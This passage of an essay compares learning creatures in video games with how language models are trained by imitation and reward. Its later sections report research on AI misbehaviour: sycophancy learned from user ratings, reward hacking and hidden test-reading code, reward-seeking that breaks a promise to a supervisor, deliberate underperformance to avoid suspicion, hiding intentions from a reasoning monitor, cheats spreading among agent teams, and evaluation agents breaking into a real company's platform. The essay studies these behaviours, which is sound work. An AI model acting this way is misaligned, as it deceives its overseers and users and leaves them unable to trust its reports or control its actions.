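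This took five to ten people several years, and Embark nearly cut the system more than once, partly because the movement didn't look good enough. The team fixed the movement with adversarial motion priors, a method that rewards a robot for moving in ways that a second network can't distinguish from sample animations. A robot whose learning is frozen also can't adapt to a new trick by itself, so players who find a safe tunnel stay safe until the next update.

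### Written rules around the learned part

The written rules in *ARC Raiders* include behavior trees, which are branching lists of conditions and actions. A tree might move a robot forward, while the learned part controls whether it climbs over a box in its way or goes around. If a designer wants the robots to give up a chase sooner, a programmer can change the tree without retraining the learned part. Singh-Blom wants to give the learned part more of these decisions as it improves, such as whether to squeeze through a gap, and expects more surprising situations as a result.

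The game publisher Electronic Arts used a similar division in the bots that test its games. *Technical Challenges of Deploying Reinforcement Learning Agents for Game Testing* (Gillberg, Bergdahl and colleagues, 2023) describes bots for *Battlefield 2042* that followed a script on foot and switched to a learned policy to fly helicopters. During development, even experts found the helicopters hard to fly, and the aircraft's handling kept changing, so programmers would have had to keep rewriting a flying script. The team advises studios to write scripts first and use learning only where scripts fall short.

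A rule can stop an action without removing the learned tendency to take it. Turn 10's rules kept strangers' Drivatars from deliberately hitting the player, but a Drivatar that had learned to ram would still do so wherever the rules allowed it. A rule can also cause distribution shift. A running robot that never practiced sudden stops may fall over when a rule stops it at the edge of a safe zone. Training the robot with the rule switched on would prevent this.

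Programmers sometimes help the learned part of a creature as well as limit it. ConsolePCGaming's *Arc Raiders’ enemies quietly cheat physics with an under-the-hood “magic” aid* describes a turning force, impossible in ordinary physics, that lets wounded robots keep chasing. Using such help should carry a penalty. If a robot earns reward for reaching players and can use the force without penalty, it has little reason to learn to balance, just as PolyWorld's creatures had little reason to look for food when giving birth took no energy.

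### Seeing a lesson and undoing it

The first *Creatures* game also let players look inside a norn by displaying the chemicals in its bloodstream. In Jenkins (1998), *From Creatures to Androids*, the series' producer Toby Simpson said that norns in *Creatures 2* would be able to state their needs, as in "Nicky very hungry, get food". He said they would also have organs, so a player could see, for example, that a norn had died of kidney failure.

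These displays show what a norn needs or what killed it, but not what it has learned. If a norn says it is hungry and then walks into a wall, it may have learned that walls are good, or it may be looking at the wrong thing. To know which problem to correct, the player needs to see what the norn has learned, a feature promised for *Black & White 2*.

A player who finds a bad lesson may still be unable to remove it. Restoring an earlier save works only if the save was made before the creature learned the lesson. Suppose a game saves every hour and keeps the last two saves. If a norn becomes obsessed with clouds in its third hour and the player notices in the seventh, both saves contain the obsession. The player can hatch another norn, which won't inherit the obsession because norns don't pass on learned behavior genetically. But the player then loses everything good the first norn learned,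 and often a pet they have grown fond of.

Erasing a single lesson would be better, but this only works if the program stores that lesson separately. In *Black & White*, a designer could in principle clear the creature's beliefs about which towns to attack and leave its beliefs about food alone. A norn's lessons are harder to separate, because the same link in its neural network can contribute to its behavior in many situations.

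Simpson's team also watched what players did and released new objects and creatures to "retro-fix" the game. This could help the next generation of norns, but an existing norn would keep what it had already learned.

### Agents that hunt for exploits

The researchers who trained the *Tao Feng* fighter suggested using such agents to find weaknesses in a game before release. Electronic Arts has since tried this in several projects. Gillberg and colleagues estimate that testing the 601 features of its game *Battlefield V* by hand would take about half a million hours, or 300 years of one person's work.

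Bergdahl, Gordillo and colleagues (2021), in *Augmenting Automated Game Testing with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, began by planting faults in small arenas. In one, a wall was missing the data that makes it solid. A scripted bot never discovered this because it followed a map of approved routes. A learning agent, which was rewarded for approaching a goal and penalized equally for moving away, learned to walk straight through the wall. In another arena, the researchers marked where agents ran out of time and so found all five spots where a player could get stuck.

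Early in training, the agents wandered over the whole map, which is good for finding places to get stuck. Later they concentrated on the fastest routes and were better suited to finding shortcuts. A studio that kept only the fully trained agent would miss much of what the earlier versions found.

The hockey game *NHL 26* was a harder test because nobody had planted the faults. In *Reward-Adaptive Iterative Discovery*, Fuchs, Gosselin-Grant and colleagues (2026) trained an attacker to score against the goalkeeper in a development version of the game. The attacker earned reward for goals, and smaller rewards for moving the puck closer and taking promising shots. The team gave it the same controls as a player, limited how often it could act, and smoothed its stick movements, so that a person could copy whatever it found.

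When the researchers trained 20 agents separately, 9 learned to score with a snapshot from the left and 11 with a backhand from the right. Testers would have had to fix these two tricks before they could expect the agents to find anything else. So the team trained the agents one after another and stopped rewarding tricks that earlier agents had found. After each agent finished training, the program recorded its most common type of shot and its average position over 100 goals. Later agents got no reward for scoring with the same type of shot within two meters of that position.

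In a run of 30 agents, which took 48 hours on one PC, 19 found a strategy that scored at least 10 percent of the time. When the team first showed its results to the game's developers, six of the strategies matched exploits that human testers had found in hours-long sessions. The experiment used an outdated version of the game, in which those exploits still worked. Fuchs and colleagues don't identify the exploits, to avoid helping players cheat.

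The method had loopholes too. The program recorded a strategy only when an agent took a shot, so at first it failed to add goals scored without shooting to the list of known tricks. Another agent shot from two places, depending on where it started. The two-meter circle was centered on its average position, which lay between them, and the agent took about a third of its shots from outside the circle. Later agents could still earn reward for those shots. If an agent divided its shots equally between two spots six meters apart, the circle would cover neither spot.

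People still have to decide which strategies are exploits and which are legitimate hockey, and they have to check the repairs. Two runs of the method found different sets of strategies, so an exploit that doesn't reappear may still be there. If each run has an 80 percent chance of finding an exploit that survived the repair, one run would miss it 20 percent of the time, and three independent runs would all miss it less than 1 percent of the time. The team's run of ten agents took 14 hours, so a tester who tries the old exploit by hand will usually get an answer sooner. Rerunning the old agent doesn't help, because even a small change in the goalkeeper can make it fail even if the exploit remains.

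Gillberg and colleagues found that agents like these will almost certainly need retraining as the game changes during development. When an agent gets stuck, developers may not be able to tell why, which makes the underlying bug harder to fix.

### Whether to let creatures learn after release

Testing before release works best if what is tested stays the same. The *NHL 26* agents looked for weaknesses in one goalkeeper. If each player's goalkeeper kept learning after release, the results would soon not apply to any player's copy. If a creature can either learn or miss each of just 20 lessons, there are 2²⁰, or about a million, possible versions of it, and testers can't try them all.

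Studios have also avoided learning for other reasons. In an old forum thread, *Role of Learning or Adaptive AI*, a developer who had asked professional AI programmers about learning was shocked by how little they cared for it, and blamed an industry built around "designer control". Dave Mark, who runs a game-AI consultancy, gave a practical reason in Game Developer's *When artificial intelligence in video games becomes artificially intelligent*. If a designer likes a trained character but wants it to do something a little more often in one situation, "you're kind of hosed", because the programmer can only retrain it and hope for the right result. With most hand-written systems, the programmer adjusts one or two settings and asks the designer to look again.

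*Why Video Game AI does not Use Machine Learning* (Skarupke, 2020) describes an enemy that chases the player for too long. In a hand-written system, a programmer can end the chase after a set number of seconds. A learning enemy needs a penalty for long chases, and the right size is hard to find. Suppose catching the player is worth 10 points and returning to patrol is worth 2. With a penalty of 5, a long chase that ends in a catch is still worth 5 points, so the enemy keeps chasing. With a penalty of 9, it is worth only 1, and if the enemy can't tell at the start which chases will be long, it may stop chasing altogether.

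Skarupke, who used to program game AI, also argues that players need to understand their opponents. Players who can predict an enemy can get better at fighting it, while an enemy that often behaves strangely tempts players to exploit its quirks instead of playing properly. Former *Sims 4* programmer Bruce Hill likewise told Game Developer that in many games the AI should be predictable and "barely intelligent".

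Most of these objections apply to frozen policies too. Embark's robots were also hard to tune, and the studio avoided some of the difficulty by retraining them and writing their tactics by hand. Learning after release adds the risk of lasting damage. A player can forget about a badly behaved robot in *ARC Raiders* by the next match, but a norn that learned to ignore food kept that lesson in every later session. Players can also cause damage deliberately. When a reader suggested collecting players' decisions to train a strategy game, Skarupke replied that players could "troll your AI, causing it to learn nonsense".

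Alex Champandard, a game-AI specialist, was more optimistic in the 2015 Game Developer article. He said developers had become "more willing to let go" and gave Drivatar as one example. In 2023, Turn 10 stopped its drivers from learning from players.

The best argument for letting creatures learn after release is that players enjoyed it. Simpson said that the team didn't fully understand some of the norns' behavior, but that it seemed more real as the team put more detail inside them. Eighteen months after the first game came out, the company knew of more than 250 websites about it, and had sold well over 1,000 copies of a specialized gene editor in under three months. Zucconi, who discovered the game at 11, still thought in 2020 that no other game came as close to keeping a pet. *Black & White* players told stories about their creatures' mistakes as often as their successes.

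This is good evidence that people loved these creatures, but weaker evidence that learning was the reason, because players could also breed norns, edit their genes and trade them online. *ARC Raiders* also shows that a game can be unpredictable without learning after release. Its robots surprised players without learning from them, and Singh-Blom said that the system survived inside Embark because the designers valued the unplanned situations it produced.

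Players cannot have the experience of teaching a frozen creature. This loss matters much more in a game about raising a pet, where a bad habit can become part of the pet's story and mostly affects its owner, than in a race or a shooting match, where other people have to put up with what the creature learned.

Even players who enjoyed teaching disagreed about how much should be able to go wrong. When the norns in *Creatures 2* forgot how to eat, players rebuilt the norns' brains so that the creatures could look after themselves. Norns in the next game coped so well that the player who silenced their instincts had found it "too easy". That player became more attached to norns that would die without help.

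## Which lessons hold for AI models trained today

Companies train language models by imitation and reward, two methods that game designers used on drivers and fighters. Once a model has learned to predict text, its developers train it to imitate good responses written by people or by other models. Then, in a stage called reinforcement learning, the model writes responses to a prompt, a grader scores them, and training makes responses like the high-scoring ones more likely. The grader might be a set of tests for code, a second model, or people. Since 2025, researchers have published enough about what goes wrong in both stages to check several of the lessons from games.

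### Users reward what pleases them

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, sycophantic. The model flattered people, endorsed their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions late on 27 April and began restoring the previous version the next day.

The update added a reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons under ChatGPT's responses. OpenAI said in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that it believed this and other changes had together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

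In an invented example, the main grader scores an honest answer 1.0 and a flattering one 0.7, while users' ratings average 0.2 for the honest answer and 0.8 for the flattering one.

| Weight on users' ratings | Honest answer | Flattering answer |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.84 | 0.72 |
| 40% | 0.68 | 0.74 |

Honest answers receive the higher reward until the ratings' weight passes one third. A developer could increase the weight several times below that point without changing which answer is rewarded more.

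A thumbs-up applies to one particular response, so ChatGPT avoids the problem of the late slap that taught a creature in *Black & White* to leave weak towns alone. It still has the problem of the pet that had only met red berries, because when an answer is both correct and agreeable, the rating doesn't show which quality the user liked. Players who slapped a creature for eating a villager were also trying to teach it, while many ChatGPT users are only reacting to an answer.

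The update did well on OpenAI's standard evaluations before launch, and the small group of users who tried it liked it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and followed the users' judgment. The user trial was poorly suited to finding sycophancy because, much like the new reward, it relied on whether people liked the answers.

There is good evidence that user feedback can teach a model to flatter, but weaker evidence about how much the thumbs data contributed to this episode. OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment. The update also changed how the model used memory and fresher data, and each change had looked beneficial on its own. OpenAI did not report retraining the model without the thumbs data, so nobody outside the company can tell how much each change mattered, as with the repaired norn genomes.

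OpenAI kept using feedback. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, it blamed the model's sycophancy on too much focus on short-term feedback and planned to give more weight to long-term satisfaction. It also promised to test for sycophancy and to let behavior problems block a launch, even when trial users like the model.

### Exploiting the score, and what else that teaches

Language models exploit faulty scores much as the boat in *CoastRunners* did. In *Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training*, researchers trained language models in four "vulnerability games", each with a loophole. One loophole let a model tamper with its reward, and another involved the model evaluating itself. The models often learned to exploit the loopholes without being told to.

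Finished products also cheat on tests. When METR, an independent evaluator, tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol before release, in its intermediate submissions the model hid code that would reveal information about a task's secret tests. METR detected cheating at a higher rate than for any other public model it had tested in that setup.

A model that learns a reward hack may also start to misbehave in other situations. A boat that learns to circle a lagoon doesn't start cheating at other tasks, because it can't do them. *Natural emergent misalignment from reward hacking in production RL* (MacDiarmid et al., Anthropic, November 2025) studies models that learned to hack the kind of training Anthropic uses for its products. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) cites it as evidence that training on open reward hacking increases misconduct on prompts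 unlike those in training.

One partial remedy, called inoculation prompting, changes how the training prompt describes the hack. Suppose a prompt tells a model to solve a problem honestly, but a faulty test rewards cheating. Every reward then strengthens the model's tendency to cheat against instructions. If the prompt instead says that any way of passing the test is acceptable in this exercise, the model can earn the same reward while following instructions. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* similarly argues that the technique can let well-intentioned models earn close to the highest reward. However, the technique leaves the faulty test in place, and Højmark and colleagues note that it can still have undesirable effects on behavior elsewhere.

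Game designers had no equivalent, since they couldn't explain to a norn that walking into walls was acceptable only temporarily. They usually changed the score instead, as Sims did when his creatures fell over instead of walking, and this still works on some problems. Rosu and Wang (2026), in *Training Alignment Auditors via Reinforcement Learning*, trained a language model to investigate other models for hidden bad behavior. They first rewarded it for how concerning its findings were, then for identifying behavior they had planted. With these rewards, the auditor learned to make up alarming findings or state conclusions it hadn't established.

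Rosu and Wang then had a judge compare two investigations of the same model, and added models with nothing planted in them. Adding these models matters because an auditor that always reports a problem is right every time if every model has one planted, but only half the time if half of them don't. The best version of their auditor, trained from Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5, scored 72.7 for audit quality, compared with 68.0 for Claude Opus 4.6, and stayed above 99 percent on a measure of avoiding false alarms. These results are strong, but they depend on the researchers' own measures of a good audit, which could also have loopholes.

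### Learning to please the grader

*Alex Meinke's Shortform* (2026) distinguishes reward hacking from reward-seeking, in which a model reasons about what would earn high reward and acts accordingly. The *CoastRunners* boat hacked its reward, but it was not reward-seeking because it had no concept of a grader. A language model that could cheat on a test but decides not to, because a grader would probably notice, is reward-seeking even though it hasn't hacked its reward.

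Such a model is hard to identify because it behaves exactly as intended whenever the grader rewards the intended behavior. Højmark and colleagues, a team from Apollo Research and OpenAI that includes Meinke, found a way to separate what the grader rewards from what the developers intend. They trained two copies of the same model on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and company memos. The documents taught one copy that its grader preferred double quotation marks in code, while OpenAI's leadership preferred single ones. The other copy learned the reverse.

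Suppose the first copy then uses double quotation marks 80 percent of the time and the second 30 percent. The 50-point gap shows that the model follows the grader's preference more than the leadership's. A model that followed the leadership would have a negative gap, and a model that ignored both would have none. The documents need to give the two parties opposing preferences because a model that learns only the grader's preference may infer that users want the same thing.

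The team checked the method on models it had trained to please the grader, users or the leadership. The method identified the right party in nearly every comparison, although the model trained to please users still leaned slightly towards the grader in three of the four evaluations.

Højmark and colleagues then applied it to four stages of a training run for OpenAI's o3 model. Averaged over 14 coding evaluations, the gap in favor of the grader grew during training, while the gaps between other parties changed little. In one evaluation, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a file-editing tool, then choose between keeping the promise and finishing the task. The table shows how often the model broke the promise.

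| Stage of training | Believes the grader rewards finishing | Believes the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

A developer who saw only the right-hand column would conclude that training had made the model more honest. The Avida organisms that stopped copying themselves during a test produced a similarly misleading result. But they had only inherited a response to the test's inputs, whereas the late o3 model sometimes wrote out its reasoning about the grader before breaking its promise.

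Training on reward hacking also seems to increase reward-seeking. The average gap in favor of the grader on one feature of coding style rose from 33 to 86 points in a version of the open model gpt-oss-120b trained to hack, and from 2 to 15 points in a version of Kimi K2.5.

These o3 versions had no safety training, so the results don't show how the released model behaves. The increase was also smaller and less certain on two of the four main coding evaluations. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried to reproduce the effect on the open model Olmo 3 and did not find it, so training by reward doesn't always produce reward-seekers. Olmo may have had too little training of the relevant kind, or the effect may depend on details of o3's training that OpenAI hasn't published.

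### What varied training removes

Varied training was one of the game designers' better remedies. Sony raced Sophy against different opponents, and Turn 10 taught its drivers several lines through each corner. Varied training may have a drawback with language models, though. *Physics of RL* hypothesizes that it makes reward-seeking more likely to emerge.

Suppose a model trains on 1,000 tasks. If they all come from one environment, a trick that works only there can earn reward on all 1,000. If they come from 100 environments with ten tasks each, the same trick can earn reward on only ten. But the strategy of working out how each task is graded, and then doing whatever the grading rewards, can still earn reward on all 1,000.

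The hypothesis rests on a toy model. In that model, the rarer such reasoning is before training, the more varied the training must be for it to take over. The boundary between taking over and failing to do so is roughly a straight line on a graph with logarithmic axes. If the slope were one, for instance, reasoning that was ten times rarer would need ten times the variety. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by van der Weij and colleagues, introduces a mathematical framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. This framework could help researchers test the hypothesis on real models.

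"Do what the user wants" also works in every environment where the graders are accurate. Suppose honest work earns full reward on 950 of the 1,000 tasks, and the other 50 have faulty tests that only a cheat can pass. Honest work earns 950 points, the reward-seeker earns 1,000, and the narrow trick earns 10. Varied tasks have nearly eliminated the trick, but only better tests can remove the reward-seeker's advantage. Even with perfect tests, honest work and reward-seeking would tie, and as Højmark and colleagues point out, training cannot penalize a reward-seeker that correctly predicts what the grader will reward.

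The game designers' experience agrees with this more than it first appears to. Variety removes only the tricks that depend on whatever is varied. Varying Sophy's opponents removed tricks that depended on the opponent, but it would not have removed a fault in the physics that made Sophy faster against everybody. The conflict arises because a racing program has no way to learn how its reward is calculated, so it can't try to work out what the grader rewards. Turn 10 could add more racing lines without creating a driver that tried to do so.

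Training in varied situations can also spread good behavior to new ones. Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues at OpenAI rewarded models for traits such as truthfulness in realistic situations from health, science, education and other fields. The models also improved broadly on other tests of alignment, meaning how well a model's behavior matches what people intend. Samyani and Jozdien (2026), in *Beneficial Trait RL*, reproduced the main results on one open model but got much weaker results on others. They suspect that their training data wasn't good enough for the newer models, which also had less room to improve.

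A model's behavior before this training also matters. *Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics* describes a "rich-get-richer" effect. The more often a model already uses a strategy, the more chances that strategy has to earn reward, so common strategies become more common. Norns hatched with rehearsed instincts for a similar reason. A norn that already tended to eat when hungry could learn early that eating helped. Developers who want a model to do what users intend may therefore do better to establish that habit before rewarding the model for passing tests.

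### Copied faults that survive filtering

Turn 10 tried to filter bad driving out of the records its Drivatars learned from, then stopped copying players altogether. A team at Google DeepMind has had similar trouble with language models that imitate the responses of another model, called the teacher.

Engels and Nanda (2026), in *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?*, studied three faults in a version of Gemini trained only by imitation: negative emotion, confusion about the date, and blackmail in a highly contrived test. Removing bad examples from the training data often works surprisingly poorly. For date confusion and blackmail, the researchers found small sets of prompts where having a different teacher write the responses removed the fault, but leaving out the prompts did not.

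So the source of the examples can matter more than any filter, as it did for Turn 10, though the reasons seem to differ. Ramming is visible in a race record, even if it is hard to say who was to blame. Engels and Nanda still don't know which examples carry the faults that survive filtering. In some examples the fault may be too mild to notice, or a teacher may pass on a trait through unrelated text. Changing teachers won't fix everything, because negative emotion depended less on the teacher.

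### Agents that copy each other's cheats

Companies increasingly run language models in teams, where each agent can read the others' work. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments, with about 20,000 agents, that tested whether cheating spreads through such teams.

Each agent got a programming problem with one faulty test that every correct solution would fail. The rules forbade writing code to fit the tests and required the agent to report a task it couldn't complete as specified. Agents in teams could also read a record of their teammates' code, usually labeled as accepted or rejected. The table gives results from several of the experiments, all with the model gpt-5.6-luna.

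| Situation | Agents that cheated |
|---|---|
| Working alone | 7% |
| In a team, with only honest work in the record | 4% |
| After seeing a cheat labeled as accepted | 94% |
| After seeing an accepted cheat that an audit had reversed | 68% |
| After an AI reviewer had judged the cheat, nearly always rejecting it | 34% |

In the first round, before they could see any teammate's work, 33 percent of the agents in teams cheated. Vaid traced this to a sentence telling them that code would be accepted if it passed the visible tests. When single agents were given that sentence, 30 of 68 cheated, compared with 4 of 68 team agents that had an empty record and weren't given the sentence.

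Agents seem to treat an accepted cheat partly as permission to cheat, which would explain why changing only the label makes such a difference. The cheat also shows them how to pass a test that honest code can't, which would explain why many agents copy rejected cheats too. If a reviewer catches a cheat but leaves it where other agents can read it, they may still copy it.

Vaid also planted one cheater in each of several networks of 256 agents. Every agent saw unlabeled work from six neighbors. On the first problem, cheating rose from 11 to 30 percent in three rounds. Reckless players in *Forza* had a more limited effect. They could put a ramming Drivatar into many other people's races, but the Drivatars did not learn ramming from one another. The pet chicken in *Creature Isle* is a closer match to Vaid's agents, since it could learn a mistake from the creature the player had taught.

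The models in these experiments had frozen policies, however, so the agents changed their behavior because of what they had just read, as *Fortnite*'s Darth Vader did when players got him to swear. Of the agents that had seen a cheat accepted, 70 percent cheated again on a new problem in the same conversation, compared with 32 percent of those that had seen an empty record. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the figures were 39 and 32 percent. When the networks moved on to a second problem, none of the 3,055 agents cheated. Vaid leaves open whether the habit could last longer if a company stored accepted cheats in a shared memory or trained its next model on them.

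After an honest agent warned the team about the faulty test, 20 percent of agents cheated if the cheat had no label yet, compared with 82 percent if the record already labeled it as accepted. Vaid recommends accepting code only after it passes hidden tests.

The effect appeared in every OpenAI model tested and in two small open models, but Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. That may not hold for Anthropic's models in general, because Hu and colleagues (2026) found that an earlier one, Claude Opus 4.7, copied teammates' hacks far more often than GPT-5.5. All of Vaid's tasks were programming problems with a faulty test, and in most experiments the first cheat was planted, so the percentages are weak evidence of how often cheating starts in ordinary work.

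### What the games could not show

A norn's brain had 16 cells for actions and nothing that could represent its designer. A language model can write programs, so it isn't limited to a short list of actions, and it was trained on a great deal of text about how people train and test models. Several remedies from games depend on the creature being as limited as a norn.

Krcah watched his "jumping" creatures and found out how they got their scores. Those creatures could not decide to score lower, but a model may behave differently because somebody is watching, which makes watching less reliable. Højmark and colleagues cite a case from Anthropic's tests of Claude Mythos, in which the model gained unauthorized access to the correct answers and then deliberately submitted a worse solution, because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks".

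Models can also be wrong about what the grader rewards, a mistake the boat could not make because it did not reason about its score. OpenAI describes a test in which a model should refuse dangerous instructions. A model may correctly recognize that this is a test of alignment but conclude that following every instruction will earn reward.

For *Black & White 2*, Lionhead promised to show players the creature's thoughts. Developers can often read a language model's written reasoning, which is more informative than anything a norn displayed, but using it to determine rewards can make it less informative. Vaid recounts an experiment by Baker and colleagues (2025) in which a monitor checked models' reasoning for signs of cheating. When the researchers made the monitor's verdict part of the reward and trained heavily on it, the models kept cheating but stopped revealing their intentions. Reasoning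 can also leave things out without such training. In about 5 percent of sampled training episodes, Anthropic found internal signs that Claude Opus 4.8 was aware of a grader that neither the prompt nor the model had mentioned.

Restoring an earlier version works better for language models than it did for norns, whose owners might not have a save from before the creature learned a bad habit. OpenAI was able to replace the sycophantic version of GPT-4o in about a day because every user had the same model and the company had kept the previous version.

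Restoring a model doesn't undo what it has already done outside its test, though. When OpenAI's hide-and-seek agents left their arena, they were still inside a simulation. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking part in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a real company's platform for sharing AI models. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that they seemed to be trying mainly to learn how the evaluation was scored. Meinke argues that training had surely never rewarded breaking into Hugging Face, so the agents must have arrived at it by pursuing a high score. The boat, by contrast, could only repeat moves that had already earned points. Meinke's claim is an inference about the agents' training, but it fits METR's finding.

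### Whether the comparison misleads

All this supports the objection that stories from games can mislead people about AI. The stories are memorable because the failures are silly and harmless. Somebody who expects misbehavior to be as obvious as a boat on fire may trust a model that behaves perfectly whenever a grader is present. Meinke complains that many academics don't see how reward-seeking differs from the old examples of reward hacking. Betley (2026), in *Thinking About LLMs in Terms of Cognitive Patterns*, suspects that the usual language for describing models is holding back research, and suggests that better language might more closely match how training changes them. A story about a vengeful creature with a hot rock explains the creature's behavior by a motive and leaves out its training.

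The reply is that the causes recur, even though the stories don't. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, show that an equation from evolutionary biology, the Price equation, also describes training by reward. Let s be how strongly a response shows some trait, and ω how many times more likely training makes that response. If each response's trait score stays fixed, the change in the average trait is

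ΔT = Cov(ω, s)

where the covariance, Cov, measures how far the two go together. Suppose half of a model's answers follow a hint from the user, and one round of training makes those answers 1.2 times as likely and all the others 0.8 times as likely. The covariance is 0.5 × 1.2 − 1 × 0.5 = 0.1, so the share that follow the hint rises from 50 to 60 percent. Nobody needs to have rewarded following hints.

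Soubki and colleagues tested this on a small language model doing multiple-choice arithmetic. They rewarded only correct answers, but included a suggested answer in the prompt. When the suggestions were right at least half the time during training, the model followed almost every wrong suggestion in a later test. A model that guesses among four options is right a quarter of the time, so following a hint that is right half the time doubles its reward. Like the berry's color in the pet example, the hint came with the reward without being the reason for it.

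The equation is weak evidence for a shared cause, because it follows from the definitions and would hold for anything that becomes more or less common. Forecasts are a harder test. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) borrowed from population genetics to predict how training by reward would change a language model, based on how common a behavior was beforehand and how much more reward it earned than the alternatives. With a constant fitted to a single run, its predictions of reward gains across 318 runs had a correlation of 0.79 with the actual gains. It could also predict whether a given misbehavior would become more or less common under different rewards.

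This answers the objection well for faults that depend on what gets rewarded, such as flattery and exploiting a test. It answers it less well for reward-seeking, which has no real precedent in these games. The games also don't help estimate how often a fault will occur in a language model or how much harm it will do.

Some researchers have explicitly drawn lessons from games. OpenAI presented its boat in 2016 as a problem for designing safe AI, and Meinke uses the same boat to explain what has changed. Højmark and colleagues begin with a game agent that learned to run to the right instead of collecting the coin it was rewarded for. Cornelisse (2026), in *Lessons from reaching level 6 in Craftax*, values games as "microcosms", small measurable worlds that contain some of the difficulties of the real one. These researchers do not make the comparisons with norns, *Black & White*, Drivatars and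 Avida. A direct test of those comparisons would be to predict, from what worked in the games, which repair will work on a language model, and then try several repairs.
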